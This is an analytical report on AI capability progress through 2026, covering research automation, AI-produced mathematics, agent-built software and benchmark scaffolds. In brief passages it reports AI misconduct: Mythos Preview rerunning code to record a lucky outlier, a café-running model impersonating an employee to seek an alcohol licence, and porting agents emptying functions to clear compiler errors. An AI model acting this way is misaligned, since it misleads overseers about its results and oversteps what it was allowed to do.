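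Anthropic reports that METR found the same division when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model faster, where each attempt receives a clear score. METR thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments.

During internal use, Mythos Preview showed poor research judgment when someone asked it to make a program run faster. After it had finished improving the program, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and then recorded an outlier as its new best result. Several Anthropic employees have worked on such problems for months, and the company doesn't expect better prompting to solve them. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher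 or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

Anthropic built a test called CoBench to track this kind of ability. The model receives the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they were on a past date and has to find the cause of a real problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5, although employees found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful.

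### Why faster tasks speed up the whole by less

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding 10 times faster. The coding now takes 4 days and the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 64 days and the team works about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding were instant, the project would take 60 days, and the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

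By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share is 10 times faster | Whole project, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |

The last row shows why a small speed-up today doesn't rule out a large one later. Raising AI's share of the work from 40% to 60% adds little speed, but once AI can do nearly everything, each remaining human task holds up a large part of the project.

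The share has to come from the way people worked before AI. If coding takes 40% of a team's time after becoming 10 times faster, 100 days of the team's current work would have taken 460 days without AI, which looks like a 4.6-fold speed-up. But the team probably writes much of that code only because AI has made it quick to write. Without AI, the team would have skipped the least valuable parts. Employees who compare their current work with doing all of it by hand will therefore overestimate how much AI helps.

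This may have affected Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview, in which technical staff reported being, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The survey was an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, and *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that the choices and the worked example may have influenced the answers.

Even a true fourfold rise in productivity wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, and that doubling its pace would take about a 40-fold productivity gain. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

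These estimates are further apart than they look. If the pace of progress is proportional to research productivity raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19 (40^0.19 ≈ 2), so a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Greenblatt's figure implies a power of about 0.4, which means progress would double at a 5.6-fold gain. On Greenblatt's estimate, one more improvement on the scale of recent ones could take Anthropic past its own threshold, while on Anthropic's figures the company is still far from it.

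METR's later result is closer to Greenblatt's estimate, but it doesn't settle the question because nobody has reliably measured how much more productive Anthropic's researchers became over the same period.

### Whether software progress could sustain itself

People still do an essential part of AI research. If AI eventually did all of it, better software would mean more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further, even if nobody built another chip. Some researchers expect this loop to produce a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some limit. Others expect the loop to slow as good ideas become harder to find.

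In the standard model, which Ho describes for Epoch AI, the answer depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Doubling the cumulative research effort on software multiplies its efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency quadruples if *r* is 2 but rises by only 41% if *r* is 0.5.

The threshold is *r* = 1, above which each doubling of software efficiency is faster than the last. Suppose that doubling efficiency also doubles research effort per month, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times the total effort. If the first doubling raises the total from 1 unit to 4, it takes 3 units of new work. The next raises the total from 4 to 16, which takes 12 units. That is four times as much work at only twice the monthly effort, so the second doubling takes twice as long.

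| Returns to research effort (*r*) | Total effort needed to double efficiency | Months for successive doublings, if the first takes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2× | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 1.4× | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

The third pattern can't continue indefinitely, because software can't become infinitely efficient, but it could produce several years of progress in a much shorter time.

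Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, so problems in measuring software progress also affect estimates of *r*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have argued that the estimates are too low because they assume software improves threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, as Ho now believes, *r* should be about twice as high, because ln(10) / ln(3) is 2.1.

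But some of the gains that the estimates attribute to research may have needed larger training runs, since some of the most important innovations depend on scale. Using Forethought's slower rate for fixed compute would cut *r* nearly in half, so the two adjustments almost cancel out. Both are too rough to show whether *r* is above or below 1.

Compute could also limit the experiments. If a company had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much compute. Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 and says that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Small experiments can also miss scale-dependent innovations.

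One reply is that AI researchers could concentrate on improvements that don't need more compute. They might find many small gains that work at every scale, or a new design that makes much better use of the largest training runs a company can already afford. Ho thinks this is probably hard, because otherwise people would have found more of these improvements already. But no one has yet searched with millions of researchers, or with researchers much more capable than the best humans.

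Better data may be a more promising way around the limit. The evidence for scale dependence comes mostly from model designs, and AI researchers might be able to keep improving RL environments without larger training runs. Epoch AI takes this possibility seriously, though better data could also depend on scale.

The timing of automation could matter as much as the value of *r* if larger training runs keep making new improvements possible, as Forethought suggests they might.

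After reviewing these arguments, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, mainly because he expects compute to be a strong constraint. But he still gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would lead to a 100,000-fold improvement in software efficiency within a year, which is five years of progress even at his estimate of tenfold a year.

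## The 2025 mathematics olympiad results and what followed

Some forecasts of faster progress start from a single impressive result rather than a measured trend. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. OpenAI's researchers attributed their result to a general advance in training models on problems whose answers are hard to check. Some people concluded that AI would soon improve much faster in many other fields.

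AI models got far better at mathematics over the next sixteen months. They also improved at work with no clear right answer, but they still do it badly, and broad measures of progress don't show a jump that the olympiad methods would explain.

### How the companies took the test

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each solution is a written proof worth up to 7 points. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, announced that its model had solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, with the same time limits as the students and no tools or internet access (reproduced in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade each proof, and they had to agree on the score. Only 26 of the 630 students scored higher, according to Scientific American's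 *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

Google DeepMind's model solved the same five problems, and its score has better outside support. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the criteria they use for students. A year earlier, the company's specialised systems had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed two to three days.

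The coordinators checked only the proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the IMO's president as saying that the organisation couldn't verify what methods or how much compute the companies used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. Riehl adds that such models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best answer.

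Google DeepMind also gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about IMO questions. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains why the exact wording of such hints matters. The coordinator would call it cheating if the prompt for the fourth problem even contained the number 6.

### Why the problems revealed little

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest happened to be a poor test that year. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team and rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, gave the five problems that AI systems solved ratings from 5 to 25 and the sixth a 50. Google had already reported a model that solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five easier problems were therefore within the range that AI systems were already known to solve, while the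 sixth was so hard that no AI system found even the right answer.

The new achievement was reliability. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and each company's five proofs were all complete. But five successes are a small sample, and a model with a 55% chance on each problem would solve all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). We therefore can't infer from the score alone that the models were close to perfect on problems of this difficulty.

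Released models did much worse, and none of those tested reached the bronze-medal threshold (The Decoder, 2025). But Epoch mentions a professor who claimed to get a gold-medal score from Google's released Gemini 2.5 Pro with only a scaffold, though nobody had independently verified this. If the claim is right, much of the improvement came from using more compute per problem.

### The argument from answers that are hard to check

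RL had worked best on tasks that are easy to check. Every answer on AIME, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999. An olympiad proof is several pages long, and an expert may need hours to grade it. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the team had developed new techniques that made models much better at such hard-to-verify tasks. His colleague Jerry Tworek said the model had received very little training specific to the IMO.

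Most paid work is also hard to grade automatically. If OpenAI could now train models on proofs, perhaps it could also train them on business plans, research proposals and well-designed software. Sheryl Hsu, another member of the team, told Scientific American that OpenAI was already applying the methods beyond mathematics. The methods were not in GPT-5 but would go into later models. Some people therefore expected much faster progress by late 2025 or early 2026.

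However, proofs may be a misleading example of hard-to-check work, because mathematicians agree closely on what makes a proof valid, even though no program can grade one written in ordinary language. Wei chose proofs partly because people agree about them more readily than about poetry. A method that teaches a model to find gaps in a proof might not help it judge a business plan, where experts disagree and the outcome takes years to appear.

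Greenblatt raised a similar doubt in his September 2025 post for Redwood Research. He thought many advances in checking proofs wouldn't carry over to checking software work, though they might help with qualities that tests miss, such as whether code is easy to understand. He also distrusted rumours from inside OpenAI, because the company had strong incentives to promote the result to its own staff.

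Google DeepMind's result gave him another reason for doubt. The company had probably reached the same score without OpenAI's exact method, which suggested that the whole field was already close. This inference is reasonable, but the two methods may have overlapped. Both companies used new RL techniques and had their models explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, and neither published enough detail for outsiders to compare the methods.

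If the advance was worth less than three months of progress in software tasks, as Greenblatt guessed, it would be almost impossible to detect in public data. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index usually rises 3.5 points in three months, slightly less than the width of the uncertainty interval for o1's score. No larger jump appeared. The model that changed many programmers' minds in late 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Wiblin knows of no better explanation for its success than more data, more compute and more RL.

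### From olympiad problems to open ones

Soon after the contest, Wei compared the 90 minutes that students have for each problem with the 1,500 hours a researcher might need for a real discovery. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he called the gap intimidating and said the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, were "still very far away". A little over a year later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven.

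The first claims that AI had produced new mathematics were overstated. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said a model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that people had already published, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). In February 2026, a group of mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed to have solved six and then withdrew one.

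In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a much clearer success. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, which disproves the conjecture however small δ is. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

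External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said this was the first time he had found a result exciting in itself when an AI had produced it autonomously, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

According to Wiblin, people had missed the answer because most believed the conjecture and so didn't try to disprove it, the argument needed tools from a distant branch of mathematics, and the work was tedious. Current models have wide knowledge and can persist through tedious work, so the result doesn't show that they have the sudden insights that Wiblin would find more surprising.

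Standard tests show a similar rise. The best score on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had fixed or removed many faulty problems by then, but the increase is too large for those corrections to explain most of it.

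Epoch was therefore right that the olympiad offered little evidence of a new ability, even though very large gains followed. It is unclear whether OpenAI's 2025 methods caused those gains. By 2026, models could write many of their proofs in a form that a computer can check, which makes much of mathematics easy to check again. Training on hard-to-check answers may therefore have contributed less to the later gains than OpenAI's early statements suggested.

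### How much of the new mathematics others have checked

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a logical error, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 others. These 17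 manuscripts reflect only the faults that people noticed quickly, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | State of checking in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproof) | May 20 | External mathematicians checked the proof |
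| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid motion | September 8 | A Lean proof exists but doesn't match the written one |
| 722 manuscripts | October 6 | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Yang–Mills theory, first half of the problem | October 26 | Five physicists accept the Lean proof; the written proof is unpublished |
| VP ≠ VNP, on the limits of efficient calculation | November 23 | Lean proofs from two companies; no documented full review by people |

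A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof by comparing the two versions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Two mathematicians working on the problem also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. If the model did start from their unpublished approach, it did less by itself.

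The physicists confirmed that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addresses the right question about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

OpenAI is no longer alone in making such claims. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic worked independently and published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Earlier in November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times and Russian press, reports that researchers have verified the proof, but this secondhand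 report is weak evidence for such an important claim. The near-simultaneous results support Greenblatt's suspicion that several companies tend to reach a new ability at about the same time, whether or not they use the same method.

### What one success leaves open

A correct proof shows that a system solved a problem at least once, with some amount of compute, but not how often it would solve similar problems. OpenAI found the unit distance result while testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems. If a model has only a 1% chance of solving each of 100 such problems, it will solve at least one 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the company can announce that one. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of inference compute. Those measurements are useful, but OpenAI picked the problem because a model had solved it, so it can't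 use them to estimate the success rate on other problems.

The cost of each solution also depends on how many attempts failed. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had resisted progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood that the company had spent less than $2,000 on each. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gives a figure of roughly $2,000 in compute but doesn't state that this was per problem. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried. If it spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems and solved ten, the average cost per solution was $20,000.

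The October release was more informative. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted its manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. The average result took as much compute as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. If failures took as much compute as successes, each published result required the equivalent of about 32 hours (3 × 4,000 / 372), which is still little compute for research.

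Even this success rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of them may be wrong. It didn't publish the prompts, and several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself. If so, the selection may have been skewed towards problems it could solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

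| Question left open by one success | Disclosure that would settle it |
|---|---|
| How often does the system succeed? | Results for every problem on a list that outsiders chose in advance |
| What does a success cost? | Compute for all attempts, including failures, and the time people spent checking |
| How much did people help? | The prompts and a complete record of the attempts |
| Does the ability extend to other work? | The same model's results on unrelated tasks |
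| Did a new method cause it? | Results from two models trained with equal compute, one without the method |

The last comparison matters most for forecasting, but it is also the least likely to become public, because competitors could use it to judge how valuable the method is.

### Work without a clear right answer

Google DeepMind soon showed that some of the olympiad methods carried over to competitive programming. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes a result that built directly on the company's IMO work. But a program can test contest code automatically, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

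Models have also become very good at office tasks with clear instructions. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers such tasks in 44 occupations. In September 2025, human graders rated the best models' work above a professional's about 40% of the time. By July 2026, AI models were doing the grading, and according to Wiblin they rated the professional's work above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. The change of graders may have inflated the later score.

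Longer and vaguer tasks are much harder for AI models. In the Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much profit as it can by running a vending machine. Within a year, the best models went from finishing with about $1,000 to finishing with about $10,000, but the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Some newer models do worse because their developers trained them to avoid ruthless business tactics, so the score partly measures ethics.

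Andon Labs has put AI models in charge of real businesses. The model running its café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, and the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and food. The model also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of the company's shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone don't show that the model is worse than an ordinary owner. A fairer test would give human managers the same money and similar premises.

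In AA-Briefcase, models do about a month of work in fields such as product management, using thousands of disorganised files. In mid-2026, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Such strict scoring can hide a lot of competent work. If each task had 20 independent requirements (an invented number), a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all 20 in about 3% of tasks. Still, an employer who needed the whole job done would have to find and fix the mistakes.

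These results date from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra. In METR's November results, models again did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

Models have improved at loosely defined work, and the tenfold rise on Vending-Bench 2 is fast. It is harder to tell whether their performance on such work is catching up with their performance on easily checked tasks, because dollars in a simulated shop, proofs and repaired programs have no common unit. Wiblin considers whether the gap is closing one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI. He also points out that outsiders don't know how much RL on easily checked tasks improves other skills. AI companies could find out by giving one copy of a model more of this training than another and testing both on loosely defined work. He suspects that some already know from their own experiments, but he has not seen anyone publish the answer.

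## Large programs written by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents completed software projects that would have taken people months or years. They used the quick feedback that software tests provide. A model that changes a program with a good test suite can often learn within minutes whether the change was good, while a model that runs a café may wait weeks to learn the same about a decision. These projects are one reason Greenblatt now expects AI research to be automated sooner. Studies of ordinary programmers found much smaller gains.

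### Two projects described by their builders

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run, in two weeks. Each agent repeatedly chose a small task, created a file to show the others that the task was taken, did the work and merged the result with theirs. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

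Carlini specified some of the design but spent most of his effort on the tests and the software around the agents. He tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults, with limited success, because new features and repairs often broke something else. One step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors allows 32 kilobytes of code, but Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it uses GCC, the established open-source compiler, for that step. Even with every optimisation on, Claude's compiler produces less efficient code than GCC with every optimisation off.

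The other project started from a working program, Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors.

Sumner, who created Bun, spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The translated program had about 16,000 compiler errors and didn't run. The agents fixed these errors, then repaired the program until it passed Bun's existing tests.

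He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At first they interfered with each other's unsaved work. Later, some got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones.

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Human input | One researcher, mostly building tests and the scaffold | One engineer, planning, monitoring and correcting the process |
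| Cost at public prices | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Tests available | Standard compiler tests, open-source programs to compile, and GCC for comparison | Bun's own suite, with over a million checks |
| Known defects | Missing step for PC processors, buggy assembler and linker, inefficient output, some programs don't compile | 19 new bugs, all since fixed; about 4% of the code is in blocks where Rust relaxes its memory checks |

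Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port. By that estimate, the agents cost $55,000 per engineer-year of work. That figure leaves out the work of writing the tests and the original program, which showed the agents exactly what each file should do. Sumner also says his team would never have spent a year on the port and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time, so the port didn't save Anthropic three engineers' salaries for a year.

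Both builders work for the company that sells the model, but outsiders can check some of what they report. The compiler's code is public. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner concluded that design and judgment matter more as AI automates implementation. In July, Willison (2026) found 563 Rust file names in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests the new version of Bun was already running on a very large number of computers.

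Carlini had tried the compiler project with each model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, produced one that could compile Linux. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, though he doesn't report whether he kept the scaffold the same.

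### Tests by people who didn't build the model

In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, models rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. Each copy's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the model never sees. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter (2026), estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI.

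Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The original code may have been in the model's training data, but models also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that were apparently in their training data.

When the benchmark was released, Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. This is rapid improvement on a test that no AI company designed, but part of it may come from larger computing budgets. Earlier coding benchmarks often stopped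 a model after $1 to $10 of computation, while a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600.

In an April 2026 piece for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described his own trials of AI agents. He gave them two software projects of a size that might take people 3 to 30 years, and instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On one project they came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. On the other they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up after themselves.

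The agents did far less on a research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well. Greenblatt estimates they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. He doesn't name any of the tasks, so others can't check these estimates.

Partly because of these trials, he raised his estimate of the time horizon on easily checked software tasks from 4 to about 20 times METR's figure, though only for tasks that need no new ideas. Twenty times a 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six working weeks. He thinks the horizon is much shorter at a 90% success rate. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he puts even the 50% horizon at a third to a half of METR's figure, so the horizon on the easily checked tasks is 40 to 60 times as long. A forecast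 based on time horizons therefore depends heavily on the kind of work it covers.

### How tests let an agent recover from mistakes

An agent that can test its own work can make many mistakes and still finish, because it keeps repairing the program until the tests pass. Without such tests, an early mistake may go unnoticed and ruin the later work that depends on it.

Suppose that a project has 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time (the numbers in this example are invented). Without tests, it finishes the project without a mistake 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). If tests catch 95% of its mistakes and it repairs all of those, its effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.1% per step, and it succeeds 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰).

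| Share of mistakes that tests catch | Chance of completing 200 steps | Number of steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 34 |
| 50% | 13% | 69 |
| 95% | 82% | 693 |

The time horizon in this example grows 20-fold although the model's accuracy at each step stays the same. The match with Greenblatt's estimate is a coincidence, but the example shows how getting modestly better at noticing and repairing mistakes can make the horizon much longer. An agent that repaired every mistake could work on a project of any length. Greenblatt believes models are close enough to this on easily checked software that each doubling of the horizon is now easier than the last.

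The quality of the tests matters a lot, as the middle row shows. Carlini found that they had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. Even Bun's million checks missed 19 new bugs. One came from a line of code that both checked a value and updated a list. Rust drops lines with this kind of check from the version that users receive, so the list was updated in the developers' test version but not in the released one.

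Tests also help only with faults that an agent can fix. Claude could measure that its code for starting Linux was nearly twice the permitted size, but couldn't shrink it enough.

For the same reason, success on large programs may not speed up AI research very much. Greenblatt thinks agents could write faster versions of experiments from an exact specification, build internal tools and test scaffolds on cheap benchmarks. But most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgment about what to try, so he expects agents that are very good only at easily checked software to speed up research moderately before hitting another bottleneck.

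### Whether a large project is just many small tasks

Agents might also succeed on these projects because the work divides easily into small parts. Bun had 1,448 files to translate, and its 16,000 compiler errors served as a list of jobs. The port took 6,502 commits (recorded sets of changes). If it would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours of work, the average commit represents less than an hour of human work. On this view, the port shows that models can reliably do thousands of short tasks, which is a smaller advance than doing a single task that takes a person a year.

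The compiler project provides some evidence for this. The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix, but got stuck when compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini got around this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could work on different files.

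However, his solution also improved the feedback. When a kernel doesn't start, an agent can tell that the compiler has a bug but not where, and the mixed kernel narrows down the location. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether the agents mainly needed smaller tasks or more informative tests.

In MirrorCode, the model has to divide the work itself, which counts against the idea that people do all the hard planning. However, the toolkit that Opus 4.7 rebuilt has more than 40 commands, many of which it could probably write one at a time. Greenblatt notes that some software is harder to build this way, such as programs that run across many computers or depend on clever algorithms. A well-tested project of that type, which a programmer has to understand as a whole, would be a better test of whether models can handle large tasks.

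The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants its program translated. It matters more for forecasts, because how much work AI could take over depends on how much work people can divide and check in this way.

### How much a scaffold can change a score

Both projects used scaffolds that most programmers don't have, and benchmark results from September 2026 show how much a scaffold can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

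The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, a 2026 post, explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

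In the harness with OpenAI's context management, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved with both harnesses. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in this harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. The gain therefore came from remembering earlier work, not from extra inference compute.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not, so the 92.1-point difference reflects both a better model and a better harness. Switching from Sol to Astra in the standard harness adds 54.9 points, and then changing the harness adds the other 37.2.

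These shares depend on whether the harness or the model is counted first. Sol's score with the better harness on this set of games isn't public. If the harness roughly tripled that score, as it did on the public games, Sol would score about 23%. Counting the harness first would then credit it with about 15 points and the model with the other 77. The model gets most of the credit in either order, but the harness's share varies from about 16% to 40%.

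ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions. OpenAI's settings are closer to what its customers use. Neither game score measures how much a better scaffold would help with a large program. Greenblatt thinks scaffolds matter most when a task would fill at least a third of the text a model can keep in view, but he doubts that they explain most of the 20-fold gap between easily checked software and METR's tasks.

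### What programmers gain in ordinary work

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

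The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Other methods gave smaller and less certain effects, perhaps because they counted some of AI's contribution as change over time.

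The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewing the extra code was the main difficulty. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure misses many kinds of fault.

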